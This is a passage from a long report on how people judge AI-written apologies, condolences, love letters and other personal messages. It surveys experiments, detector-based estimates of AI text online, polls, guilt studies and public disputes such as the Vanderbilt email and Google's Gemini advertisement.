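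Cao and Li then showed their participants a second message, with no hint of AI. Some participants had watched a 90-second video beforehand about the use of AI in everyday conversation. They were more suspicious of the second message than the others were, and this suspicion made it seem less sincere. In the experiment on thanks, suspicion also made people less willing to return the kindness.

If this happens outside the laboratory, one person's AI use can harm people who had no part in it. After the colleague's admission, the daughter might reread her other letters, wonder whether they were written with AI too, and feel less need to answer. That would change what people do for each other as well as what they think, though the experiment measured only what students said they would do in the role of a teacher.

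The Airbnb study suggests that suspicion might be most damaging while only some people use AI. Its participants mistrusted AI-written profiles only if they thought other hosts had written their own. The signalling argument explains this fairly well. When every host uses AI, readers learn nothing about a host, good or bad, from his use of it or from the charm of his profile.

Suspicion may also fall on some people more than others. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, asked participants to assess press releases by imaginary freelancers and say whether each had used AI. Participants rated the work lower and were less inclined to hire the writer when they suspected AI. The study found some evidence that suspicion varied with the writer's gender and nationality, but none that readers who suspected AI penalised one group more than another. The same readers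 reported both suspicion and ratings, so poor writing may have caused some of the suspicion. Still, someone who writes a careful condolence letter in a second language could easily be suspected of using AI.

### The cost of admitting it

Disclosing AI use would spare honest writers this suspicion, but senders have little to gain from it. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts and investors, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people who admitted using AI at work were trusted less. Lee notes that those who hid it were trusted even less if someone else exposed them.

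Someone who cares only about her reputation should therefore compare *D*, what she loses by admitting AI use, with *q* × *E*, her average loss from hiding it, where *E* is what she loses if others find out and *q* is the chance that they do. She does better to hide it whenever *q* is less than *D*/*E*. If being found out is twice as bad as admitting it, she should admit it only if she has more than an even chance of being caught. For a private letter that chance is usually tiny, so severe blame for those who get caught will do little to make others honest. Most people who disclose AI use will need some other reason, such as a belief that they would otherwise deceive the reader.

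Glikson and Asscher (2023), in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, found that people saw apologies written with AI tools as less authentic and were less willing to forgive the sender, even if the sender volunteered that they had used AI. This did not happen when the sender used only one of the three available tools. People seem to tolerate help as long as the apology stays close to what the sender meant to say.

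Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a penalty both for messages that AI wrote entirely and for those it only assisted. Their 547 participants called disclosure important, yet rated disclosed AI writing lower. These responses are compatible, since a person can value being told about AI use and still think worse of the sender for it. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people prefer open use to secret use when they compare the two directly. But the reader of a single letter doesn't make that comparison. If the letter doesn't mention AI, she compares it with one that the sender wrote himself.

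AI labels matter less when readers mainly want information. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which an AI label on nutrition advice made little difference. However, only about 42% of those who read the labelled text remembered that it had named a source. A small AI label at the foot of a condolence letter might likewise ease the sender's conscience but go unnoticed by the reader.

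### A broken norm or a weaker signal

A reader who thinks less of an AI-written apology may believe that the sender has broken a social norm that people write their own apologies, or may just find the apology less convincing. Other good evidence of remorse can make up for a less convincing apology, but it won't excuse breaking the norm.

Khadpe and colleagues interpret their results as showing that AI-assisted messages are weaker evidence about the sender, but a social norm could produce almost the same pattern. If people are expected to fulfil their obligations personally, using AI would lower ratings for thanks and apologies, which people owe each other, but not for bragging or blame, which they don't. The second study found this pattern. A clear increase in how warm people seemed when they blamed others would have favoured the signalling explanation, but labelling messages as AI-assisted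 did not produce one.

Zhu and Molnar's second experiment is similarly ambiguous. Participants who knew about the AI thought the sender had made less effort and that the message reflected his feelings less accurately. Dolan reports that these two beliefs completely explained the penalty. The doubts about accuracy suggest that participants saw the message as a weaker signal of his feelings, but effort could have mattered to them either as evidence that he cared or because he owed it.

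Readers' comments sometimes sound like complaints. One of Zhu and Molnar's participants would have been hurt that Alex "didn't even take the time to thank me himself". She seems to think he owed her that. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, collected many more such comments from 261 people in Japan. Participants read texts of many kinds and, like the daughter, formed an opinion before they learned about the AI. They rated the writers, then rated them again after being told what share of each text AI had supposedly written.

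Ratings fell further as AI wrote a larger share of the message. Trust, likability and apparent care fell most in personal writing, such as a letter to a friend in hospital. Among the comments on personal writing, 29 were objections that AI didn't belong in that sort of message, and 10 were complaints about a lack of effort. The 29 objections sound like appeals to a norm, but one of those readers explained that even a little AI in an apology raised doubts about whether it was sincere, which is a worry about evidence. Participants who answered the same questions twice may have guessed that the researchers expected their answers to change.

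People may also value another person's attention for its own sake, apart from any norm. Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine experiments in which over 6,000 participants read identical sympathetic replies labeled as human or AI. Lee reports that the replies seemed more authentic with the human label. A chatbot that is open about being one isn't neglecting a friend's duty, so the lower ratings were hardly a punishment for that. Participants may have felt that nobody had listened to them, which would be true if the label was accurate.

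A better test would tell participants that the sender had already proved his affection, like the friend who sat with the father in hospital every day for a month. If they still thought less of him for sending an AI-written letter, weak evidence of affection couldn't be the reason. The experiments so far have mostly asked what kind of person the sender seems to be, but someone can seem cold without having failed in any duty. Researchers could also ask directly whether the sender had wronged the recipient and owed an apology.

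### Imaginary friends

Such a test would work best with real friends, but this research almost never studies them. In the scenario, John and the participant had grown close, but the participant had read only a few sentences about him and had little to judge him by except one message. Tom has known Nadia for years, so an AI-written apology should change his opinion of her character much less, though it might hurt him more because he expected better from her. Experiments with invented people can't show which of these effects matters more.

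The participants were also mostly volunteers from online platforms, who earned a dollar or two for a short survey. They risked nothing by saying they wouldn't forgive John, whereas Tom could lose a friend if he refused to forgive Nadia. Tom could also talk to her about it. Hohenstein's pairs did have real conversations, but about policy, so the results give little idea of how a quarrel between friends would go.

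Zhu and Molnar's AI version was also extreme, since Alex hadn't changed a word. Many people who use AI for a difficult message presumably write some of it themselves. But similar penalties have appeared in the United States, China and Japan, so they are unlikely to be specific to one country's manners.

### Is the penalty fading?

People who know AI well seem to mind its use less. In Nakano and colleagues' study, readers who were more familiar with AI lowered their ratings less, and Lee reports the same of people in Schilke and Reimann's experiments who viewed the technology favourably. Molnar writes in The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day penalised its use slightly less than those who rarely or never used it. If familiarity causes the tolerance, the penalty should shrink as more people use AI. But people who already saw nothing wrong with AI-written messages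 may have started using AI sooner.

There is little evidence on how the penalty for using AI to write messages changes over time. Zhu and Molnar found much the same penalty twice, seven months apart, but typed condolences took decades to become acceptable. Researchers found a penalty in 2019 and again in 2026, but the messages and questions differed too much to tell whether it had grown or shrunk.

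Even a clear decline in the penalty for using AI would be easy to misread. Suppose someone repeated Zhu and Molnar's experiment in 2030 and readers thought as well of Alex when they knew a chatbot had written the email as when they didn't know how it was written. They might have come to accept AI-written thanks as real thanks, in which case the duty to thank someone would have changed form. Or they might have become so suspicious of every email that learning about the chatbot didn't change their opinion.

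If the readers who know that Alex wrote every word rated Alex no higher than the other groups did, that would mean people had stopped caring who writes such messages. A much higher rating would mean that people still cared as much as ever and had only stopped believing what they read. There are already small signs that proof of human writing can earn extra credit. When Nakano's participants learned that a text was written without AI, some praised the author for it, as people had come to do with handwritten notes.

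## What AI is already doing to everyday writing and speech

Readers in one of Zhu and Molnar's experiments behaved as if there were a one in five chance that a chatbot had written the email they read. Researchers can't compare that figure with the true share of AI-written apologies and condolences, because they can't read people's private letters. They have mostly counted AI writing in public text, and relied on interviews and online confessions to study private writing.

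### How much public writing involves AI

Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024, AI had helped write about 18% of consumer complaints to a US financial regulator and 24% of corporate press releases, as Chen and Chen (2026) report in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*. These estimates rely on statistical patterns in the wording, since few people say how they wrote a complaint. Getting help with the wording breaks no obvious duty, because a complaint has to be true but needn't be personal.

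AI writing has spread since then. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI* (2026) analyzed almost half a million English-language webpages from the past five years with an AI detector. In a random sample from July 2026, 10% of all pages and more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release showed significant signs of AI authorship. False alarms can't explain much of this, because the detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 9% of those from January 2026.

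Webpages include a lot of advertising and product descriptions. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated With Greater Engagement and Productivity*, studied something more personal, 995,629 posts of at least 50 words on the professional networking site LinkedIn. People published them between June 2025 and February 2026. The detector put 23.2% of the posts in its "AI-generated" class, but it also put 6.6% of posts from 2012 to early 2022 there, before ChatGPT existed. If it makes such mistakes equally often on recent posts, and catches every post that AI really generated, the true share *p* follows from:

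0.232 = *p* + 0.066 × (1 − *p*)

*p* = (0.232 − 0.066) / (1 − 0.066) ≈ 0.18

The true share is higher if the detector misses some AI posts. It is much harder to estimate how many people used AI for lighter editing, because the detector classified only 42% of the older posts as "human-written."

Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, published higher figures. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, they come from a browser extension that checks posts as its users scroll. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives these percentages of fully AI-generated posts for April to June 2026:

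| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Longer posts |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

People who install an AI detector may not have typical feeds, so I would trust the differences between platforms more than the levels.

404 Media, another news site, quotes the company's conclusion that people readily let AI speak for them in professional settings under their own names, but do so less on casual and anonymous sites. It also reports that AI is far more common in original posts than in comments. On Reddit, humans wrote 98% of replies. Replying is the closest activity on these sites to answering a letter, and people still mostly write their replies themselves. A condolence letter is a different case, since it is personal but also signed, and many people find it hard to write.

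On LinkedIn, writers seem to lose nothing by using AI without disclosing it. Wu and colleagues compared posts by the same author and found that a 0.1 increase in the AI detector's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. Most of this difference was because the AI-assisted posts were longer and contained fewer links. Writers who markedly increased their AI use got 5.6% more engagement per post, while those who cut back got 6.4% less. AI may not be the cause, since people who badly want attention may both use AI and try harder in other ways. But the result is consistent with the experiments in which readers penalised AI use only when they knew about it.

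### Agents that send messages

The colleague who wrote to the daughter had to ask ChatGPT for a letter, read it and post it. Newer AI agents can do more of this themselves. OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September 2026. If the user gives them access, they can send emails, browse the web and buy things without being asked. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that in December OpenAI extended access from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20.

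Better figures are available for Meta's rival agent, Muse. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer use it regularly. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, based on internal data from a few weeks after the launch, reports that just over 3 million people gave it at least one prompt a week. Later in October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about a quarter of those who had set up Muse used it daily, which would be some 2.5 million people. Connecting it to email and calendars was a popular use, according to a Ukrainian news article, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026).

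These are counts of users, not messages, and someone who connects an email account may only want their inbox tidied. OpenAI tests its agents on chores that nobody minds a friend delegating, such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from mailing lists.

Still, an agent with access to Nadia's email could answer her friend's news about the diagnosis before Nadia had seen it. Keverenge (2026) notes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. If Nadia reads her friend's email before approving the reply, she at least knows about the diagnosis. If she approves ten replies in a row without reading them, she is doing what Thornborough disliked in letters marked "Dictated but not read".

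### What readers can no longer tell

Job applications are a natural place to look for the loss of signals predicted in the arithmetic about condolence letters. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies how generative AI affects such signals, and Chen and Chen cite it as evidence that written applications lost signalling value once they took little effort to produce.

When applicants use AI to write cover letters, employers lose information, but the applicants break no duty. An applicant owes an employer the truth about her qualifications, but not an evening's work on a letter. Employers can also replace the letter with an interview or a test, while a grieving daughter can hardly check whether her father's colleagues meant their condolences.

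Chen and Chen studied what happens when people ask AI to "polish" a message they have already written. They told four small AI models, which anyone can download, to rewrite 33,841 messages without changing the meaning. Human readers had rated most of the original messages for qualities such as hostility, politeness or distress. In one case, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

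The readers in this study were also AI models, trained to estimate the human ratings from the text. Chen and Chen measured how well the estimates correlated with the ratings before and after polishing, then divided the second correlation by the first to get the share of the signal that remained. When Llama-3.1-8B polished the text, the correlation for hostility fell from 0.830 to 0.345, so about 42% remained. The table compares this model with Qwen3-14B, which rewrote much less.

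| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text changed | 36% | 10% |
| Hostility signal kept | 42% | 94% |
| Politeness signal kept | 67% | 97% |
| Distress signal kept | 86% | 101% |
| Emotional intensity signal kept | 93% | 98% |
| Empathy signal kept | 95% | 105% |
| Irony signal kept | 101% | 101% |

Figures above 100% mean that the readers did slightly better with the polished text. Across all models and instructions, for each additional 10% of a message that changed, the hostility signal fell by about 10 percentage points and the politeness signal by about 8, but the irony and empathy signals each fell by less than one. Much of the loss came from deleting swear words and repeated punctuation. Llama removed swearing from 82% of the messages that contained it, and Qwen3-14B from only 26%.

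However, the percentages for empathy measure only whether readers could still put messages in the right order, and adding warmth to every message leaves that order intact. Llama's polishing did make messages seem more empathetic, especially the coldest ones. So if Nadia polishes her condolences and Tom doesn't, she may seem the warmer friend even if he cares more.

Readers can't easily correct for this kind of editing. When Chen and Chen retrained a reader on polished messages, it recovered only 39% of the hostility signal that Llama had removed, because very different messages had become almost the same. They also simulated a search for the most hostile tenth of writers, with half of all writers using AI to polish their messages. The search found 73% of the hostile writers who wrote unaided, but only 6% of those who used AI.

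People who know the writer have other clues, and the best current models may edit differently from these small ones. Qwen3-14B's results show that polishing doesn't have to remove much. Removing the insults may not leave anyone worse off, since a considerate person would have deleted them anyway. But people often calm down as they rewrite their own furious messages. With AI, Nadia could send Tom a civil complaint while she was still angry enough to call him names. Even Llama kept most of the signal of emotional intensity, so Tom might see that she was angry, but not that he had nearly lost her as a friend.

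### Messages between partners

Wang and Luppi (2026) studied higher-stakes messages in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*. They collected 131 public items from 2023 to 2026, including Reddit posts, videos, essays and news stories, about using AI to write, edit or interpret messages to a partner. Of these, 62 were by people who had used AI and 26 were by partners who had received the results. The collection can't show how common the practice is because Wang and Luppi looked for varied and revealing cases, with search terms such as "AI wrote my apology". They expect that secret and disputed use is overrepresented.

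Most users described AI as a kind of translator. They already felt sorry or hurt, but couldn't find the words to say so without making things worse. Wang and Luppi call finding the words "articulation labor" and distinguish it from the feeling itself, which nobody can have for someone else. Many users thought sincerity depended on the feeling. One compared an AI-written message to a well-chosen greeting card.

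Others thought that an apology isn't really yours if AI wrote it, and partners who found out on their own were often the harshest. One woman learned that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for several months of apologies. The most popular reply to her post objected mainly to the lying. The husband may have meant every word, but he hid that he hadn't written them, unlike someone who sends a card with a printed verse.

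Feeling and wording also aren't always easy to separate. One user couldn't tell whether they were angry or hurt until ChatGPT asked them a question. The question may have helped them discover what they felt, or it may have suggested a feeling that they then adopted. Either way, ChatGPT helped with more than the wording. This gives some support to Weirich's view that finding the words is part of caring, although a patient friend might have asked the same question.

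People use AI to read messages as well as write them. They paste in an ambiguous text and ask what their partner meant. One writer uploaded the whole chat history of her relationship and got a reply describing her boyfriend as the better communicator. Someone who does this may be paying closer attention to their partner than before, unlike someone who has AI summarise a letter to avoid reading it. But the partner wrote those messages for one person and never agreed to share them.

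### Speech and attention

Some people also bring AI into spoken arguments with their partners. Wang and Luppi quote a man who felt "ambushed with the thoughts and opinions of a robot" because his girlfriend kept asking ChatGPT for relationship advice. Wojtowicz and DeDeo's argument implies that spoken apologies have an advantage over written ones, but that advantage shrinks if people can consult a chatbot before answering.

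Another couple, stuck in a recurring argument about chores, turned on ChatGPT's voice mode and had it "translate" each side to the other. The woman found it helpful that neither had to be "the bad guy". Both of them knew what the AI was doing, and they were still trying to understand each other, so their use of it is closer to seeing a couples' therapist than to hiring a ghostwriter.

AI could also affect speech through vocabulary. Pew Research Center found that words AI models favour, such as "delve" and "testament", more than doubled in frequency on webpages between January 2023 and January 2026. Almost all of that rise had happened by January 2024, but the share of .com pages with signs of AI authorship more than doubled afterwards, so the words are a poor measure of how much people use AI. They would be even harder to interpret in recorded speech, because a speaker might be reading an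 AI-written script or might have picked up the word from colleagues. A person who says "delve" because everyone else does is following a convention of language in Lewis's sense, but that isn't evidence of whether she thinks people should write their own apologies.

Someone who sends an AI note-taker to a meeting instead of attending can find out later what people said, but hasn't listened to them. That may be fine when a colleague is presenting sales figures, but a colleague who wants to explain how badly the team has treated her needs someone there to listen.

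### Comforting strangers

Volunteers on online mental health forums reply to people they have never met. In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a writing assistant into a copy of Reddit and watched 15 people with experience of such forums use it. Each participant answered four or five real posts and could have the assistant draft a reply or improve their own. Nobody in distress received these replies, so the study shows what helpers thought of the tool but not whether it helped anyone.

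Eight of the participants usually only read the forums because they were uncomfortable writing replies. Several said the assistant would make them more willing to answer. One had been afraid of saying the wrong thing and liked having somewhere to start. If such people began to reply, AI would have helped them acknowledge posts they had previously left unanswered, much as it helped the colleague with dyslexia write his letter.

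The same participant worried that easy replies would stop people thinking about how the person in distress felt. Kim and colleagues distinguish effort that only keeps people from helping, such as struggling to begin, from the effort of thinking about someone's situation, which is part of what that person receives. The order of work also seemed to matter. Participants who wrote first and then asked for improvements tended to feel that the reply was theirs, while some who started from an AI draft felt like proofreaders.

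Several participants wouldn't use AI for posts about suicide, however good the replies were. One participant would use it to answer an anonymous stranger but not someone she knew. This fits the idea that people owe more personal attention to friends, although she was describing what she would do, not what everyone must do.

Participants also predicted that if the tool became common, people would start to doubt replies written without it. Kim and colleagues call this "authorship spillover". They didn't observe it, but it resembles the suspicion Cao and Li produced in their experiments. If Pangram's figure for Reddit replies holds on these forums, such doubts would nearly always be mistaken at present, but they could still leave a lonely person feeling that nobody had answered.

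### Is any duty changing?

The large counts show that people's behavior has changed, but mostly in writing that nobody had a duty to do without help. Companies, for example, have never owed the public a personal style in their press releases, though they may owe it accuracy.

The smaller studies address beliefs about duty more directly, and they mostly suggest that older expectations survive. For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan. Nine accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but eleven did not use AI to encourage or emotionally support students. Several government-school teachers wouldn't let it mark quizzes even when there was an answer key, because they expected students to look for signs of the teacher's own effort. They may have thought they owed students that effort,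 or may only have wanted to avoid complaints. Farooq and colleagues relied on the teachers' accounts and didn't watch them work.

Companies are also responding to complaints. In July 2026 LinkedIn added a button for reporting posts that seem like "AI slop". *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also replaced a tool for enhancing posts with one that proofreads them without changing the writer's voice. People who press the button may be enforcing a norm that members write their own posts, or they may just be bored by the post.

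The users who compared AI messages to greeting cards are proposing a new convention, in which a message is sincere if the sender means it, whoever wrote the words. They can't establish it alone, because the person who receives an apology also has to see it as one. Some partners have accepted the change. One woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but she decided that it showed he cared, and the message led to conversations they had been avoiding. In Wang and Luppi's collection, though, partners who were told about the AI objected far more often than they approved.

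## What people say is owed, in surveys and public disputes

Wang and Luppi found many more objections than approvals, but they had searched for disputes. National polls could show how common such objections are if pollsters asked about apologies and condolences. Public disputes still show what people demand of each other and whether the accused admit that the demand is fair.

### What pollsters have asked

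The most direct survey question about morality is three years old. YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023) asked 1,000 American adults whether various uses of AI were always, sometimes or never morally acceptable. Each respondent saw ten of the twenty uses.

| Use of AI | Always | Sometimes | Never | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an email to a colleague | 14% | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| Write a recommendation letter | 12% | 29% | 37% | 22% |
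| Simulate conversation when lonely | 11% | 39% | 25% | 25% |

More people ruled out using AI for a recommendation than for an email, perhaps because the reader of a recommendation wants the writer's own judgment. The "sometimes" answers are hard to interpret because people could choose "sometimes" for different reasons. One person might let a chatbot arrange a meeting but not console a grieving colleague, while another might object only to using it for confidential emails.

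Newer polls are less helpful than their titles suggest. In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), respondents said whether AI tools should be allowed to do 15 things, from giving financial advice to explaining how to make weapons, but writing to a friend was not on the list. In April 2026, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) returned to emails but covered conduct. In that poll, 20% of Americans had used AI to write an email to someone, 23% would consider it and 52% would not. Those 52% may think it wrong or may find it easier to write their own emails.

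Few people seem to send messages written entirely by AI, or at least few admit it. In YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025), 37% of adults said they used AI to help them write, even if rarely. Of those, 8% said they had sent entire AI-written documents or messages without editing them, which is about 3% of all adults. So the chatbot-written emails in Zhu and Molnar's experiments were unusual for 2025.

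In Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, 5,023 adults imagined liking or trusting something and later finding out that AI was involved. When it was a political candidate's speech, 71% said they would like the candidate less. This is surprising because politicians have long been known to use speechwriters. Perhaps the convention that excuses a human ghostwriter doesn't yet cover AI. But the survey had no question about a speech by a human ghostwriter, and Americans are wary of AI in politics generally. The survey also didn't cover personal messages.

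By contrast, the survey report *How Should AI Tools Be Used?* lists help with writing personal communication among the uses of AI with the strongest public support. Respondents may have taken "help" to mean tidying up an email, and they might have answered differently about wedding vows. Someone could support AI help with "personal communication" and still be appalled by an AI-written condolence letter, and pollsters would have to name the occasion and say how much the AI wrote to detect that objection.

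### Guilt among senders

Vignette experiments, which use short invented scenarios, come closer to the right question. *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes five such experiments. Participants imagined sending a loved one a heartfelt message, such as a birthday card or love letter, and reported more guilt if AI had written it than if they had written it themselves.

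The comparisons with other kinds of help are more revealing:

- Participants felt no guilt about a greeting card with a printed message.
- They felt as guilty when a friend had secretly written the message as when AI had.
- They felt less guilty if the recipient was an acquaintance and not a close friend.
- They felt less guilty if they never delivered the message.

Givi and colleagues attribute this pattern to dishonesty. A person who signs an AI-written message takes credit for someone else's words, whereas nobody thinks the buyer of a greeting card wrote the verse. The result for the friend shows that the guilt isn't a reaction to machines. People already thought it wrong to pass off another person's words as their own in a love letter, and they apply the same rule to AI.

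Lying to an acquaintance is still lying, so the difference between friends and acquaintances needs explaining. In TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living*, Hass says guilt arises when the recipient expects genuine personal investment. An acquaintance expects less, so the sender misleads them about less. If that is right, the father's old colleague may have felt little guilt because he thought of the daughter as an acquaintance. She had assumed he sat down and thought about her father, so he misled her more than he realised.

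*The Antecedents and Consequences of Consumer Guilt* (2026), a research review, traces guilt to a belief that one has violated a "social, personal, or ethical norm". The experiments don't show which kind of norm the participants had in mind. A woman who prides herself on her letters might feel guilty about using AI to write them even if she thought it fine for everyone else. Her standard would be personal, and she wouldn't owe it to other people to keep it.

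As Givi and colleagues describe them, the experiments also don't seem to include the important case in which participants imagine telling the recipient that AI wrote the message. If telling the recipient removed the guilt, senders recognise only a duty to be honest about who wrote the message. If some guilt remained, they also think they owe the recipient their own words.

In ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press report, Hass says that "everyone felt guilty", including people who had used AI before. But using AI for recipes or spreadsheets is very different from using it for love letters. People who have sent many AI-written birthday messages might soon have stopped feeling guilty about it.

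The same report describes a "confession box" for AI secrets that the artist Olivia Tai has set up more than a dozen times in American cities. One passer-by had used AI to write a letter for a girlfriend's grandmother's 80th birthday, and another had let ChatGPT write every text to a boyfriend. People with a clear conscience had no reason to stop at a box marked "confession", so the notes can't show how common such guilt is. They do show that some people, like the imaginary Moldovans in the swimming pool, break a rule they still accept.

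Guilt is good evidence that someone accepts a rule, but much weaker evidence that the rule is right. Hass is glad that people feel guilty because guilt reveals "our interpersonal wrongdoings". It often does, but people can also feel guilty about something harmless. The woman with arthritis who asked Abigail Van Buren whether to apologise for typing her letters was wronging nobody.

### Judgments of people who use AI

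In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025), participants judged other people instead of imagining their own guilt. The research covered six studies with nearly 4,000 people in Britain, according to Collins in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*. Participants rated people who used AI for tasks ranging from computer code to a marriage proposal. They were hardest on those who used it for love letters, apologies and wedding vows, and saw them as lazier, less caring, less authentic and less trustworthy. They were far less critical of people who used AI for a recipe or a schedule.

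A general dislike of AI can't explain why the task mattered so much. The participants also seem to have judged mostly as onlookers. An onlooker's criticism is somewhat better evidence of a social norm than a recipient's, because a recipient may only be sorry to have missed something nice.

Participants in a test thought less of senders who used AI for love letters, vows and apologies, even though the senders were open about it, according to an article from the University of Guelph. The senders had used AI in what should have been the most acceptable way, asking only for ideas and feedback and not copying its wording.

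This is hard to reconcile with Hass's explanation, because if dishonesty were the whole problem, admitting to AI use would solve it. Claessens and colleagues found that when senders put in less effort, the message seems less their own and they seem to care less about the task. Senders and onlookers may therefore have different duties in mind. Nadia could tell Tom that ChatGPT had helped with her apology and feel that she had behaved properly, but their friends could still think badly of her.

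Even so, the onlookers may not have thought that Nadia had broken a rule, since low ratings for care are as ambiguous here as in the experiments on labelled messages. Calling someone lazy is closer to blame, but people also call each other lazy for harmless things like buying ready-grated cheese. A direct answer to "Did she wrong him?" would be clearer than any of these ratings.

### Vanderbilt and Google

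Public disputes come closer to showing what people believe is owed, because critics say what they think someone should have done. In February 2023 a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. A few days later, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed its students about looking after one another, with a line at the bottom crediting ChatGPT. Students complained that administrators who wrote about community should have reflected on the deaths themselves. An associate dean soon apologised and called the use of ChatGPT poor judgment, and two administrators stepped back from their duties while the college investigated.

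Vanderbilt's email named ChatGPT, so concealment can't have been the main complaint. Critics felt the administrators owed students some thought of their own. The apology may show that the administrators accepted this obligation. By the test that Southwood and Eriksson take from Hart, people accept a rule if they admit that criticism is fair when they break it. The administrators didn't argue that university condolences are always formulaic, though Weirich later made that case for them. Institutions sometimes apologise just to end a row, so we can't be sure what they believed. But they evidently didn't expect a defence to work, like Rumsfeld when he promised to sign every condolence letter.

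During the 2024 Paris Olympics, Google advertised its Gemini chatbot with a film about a fictional fan letter. A father wants his daughter's letter to the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone to be just right, so he asks Gemini to help write it. Critics replied that a child should write such a letter in her own words, however clumsy, and that an athlete would much rather receive that. Google stopped showing the advertisement during Olympic coverage, but said the film had tested well with audiences beforehand.

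The critics mostly blamed the father, and Google for presenting him as a good example. They can't have meant that the girl would wrong McLaughlin-Levrone, since nobody owes an athlete a fan letter. Their complaint resembles Olberding's point that parents teach children to say "thank you" so that they learn to feel grateful. A father who has a chatbot express his daughter's admiration may be depriving her of that practice. One letter would do her little harm, but Google's advertisement invited millions of parents to do the same.

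The test audiences presumably saw a sweet film about a father and daughter, while the columns and posts about it came from people it annoyed. Both reactions may have been sincere. The row shows that a fairly large number of people cared about children writing their own letters, but not that most people did.

Later disputes have been smaller and more personal. Collins mentions a widely shared Reddit post by a newlywed who was deeply hurt to discover that her partner had used ChatGPT for his wedding vows. Couples have always been able to use vows from a prayer book, but she had believed these were his own. In August 2026, The Daily Dot's *Woman Gets Love Letters From Her Date* (2026) reported strong online reactions to love letters with an unexpected link to AI. Strangers who take sides in such cases help enforce a norm, though they hear only one partner's story.

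### Proposed rules

Etiquette writers have begun to offer rules, as they did for the typewriter. AARP's *I’m Writing a Friend’s Eulogy. Can I Use AI?* approves of AI for project timelines and brainstorming, but discourages it for eulogies, vows, personal letters and thank-you notes. The article still allows people to take ideas from AI for these personal messages, as long as the result sounds "not only human, but like you". Givi and colleagues similarly suggest using AI to get past writer's block, then adding details that only the sender would know.

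Someone who follows this advice and edits a draft to sound like themselves may think seriously about the dead friend, or may only disguise who wrote it. Thornborough made a similar mistake when she recommended a clerk whose handwriting resembled the boss's. Hass's results suggest that senders feel guilty about misleading people, and a better disguise misleads people more. It would be safer to advise people to think first and then decide whether they need the AI.

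Sarah Newman of Harvard University's metaLAB offers a simpler test in the Associated Press report: people who wouldn't be comfortable telling their partner that AI wrote their vows shouldn't use it. This test catches most deception, but it depends on the user's sense of shame. A man who sees nothing wrong with AI-written vows passes even if his partner would be devastated, while a man with dyslexia may fail because he is embarrassed about his spelling.

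Tai and Claessens both accept exceptions for people with dyslexia or other learning disabilities, and for couples who don't share a native language. These exceptions fit a rule meant to ensure that people make an effort for each other better than a rule that every word must come from the sender. Someone who struggles to write in his wife's language, and uses AI so that she will understand him, is hardly avoiding effort. Two people's views don't show how many others agree, but a poll could easily measure that.

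Recipients can also set their own rules. In November 2026 the journalist Yael Grauer published a policy titled *So You Want to Send Me AI-Generated Work*. She says she will "probably not" read an AI-generated analysis, because checking dozens of pages for errors takes her so long. If nine of ten conclusions are doubtful, she stops trusting the sender about the tenth. Senders often assure her that they have checked everything, but she often finds that they haven't.

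Her complaint is more about readers' time than sincerity. Before AI, writing a long analysis usually took longer than reading it, so senders had a reason to be brief. Now a sender can produce in a minute what takes a reader an afternoon to check. Grauer is in effect proposing a new duty to check and shorten AI work before asking someone to read it. The old advice to follow the recipient's wishes left senders guessing what those wishes were. Publishing a rule solves that problem, but few people will publish one for condolence letters.

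In *It's Not Illegal, But It's Rude*, published by In the Meantime, Bianca Wylie argues that much AI use at work breaks no law or company rule but still makes colleagues feel slighted or ashamed, and that organisations have no agreed norms for dealing with this. She wants colleagues to talk about what bothered them and try to do better next time. She doesn't propose a fixed code, and she doesn't want a handful of technology companies to set the norms. Her essay advertises a workshop on AI etiquette, so she has some interest in the problem seeming unsolved.

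Wylie is probably right about offices, where people use AI for many purposes and the 2023 poll found no agreement even about emails. She would be less right about love letters, because Claessens's and Hass's participants seem to have had fairly definite views about those without needing a workshop to form them.

### A living norm, a norm under strain or a new irritation

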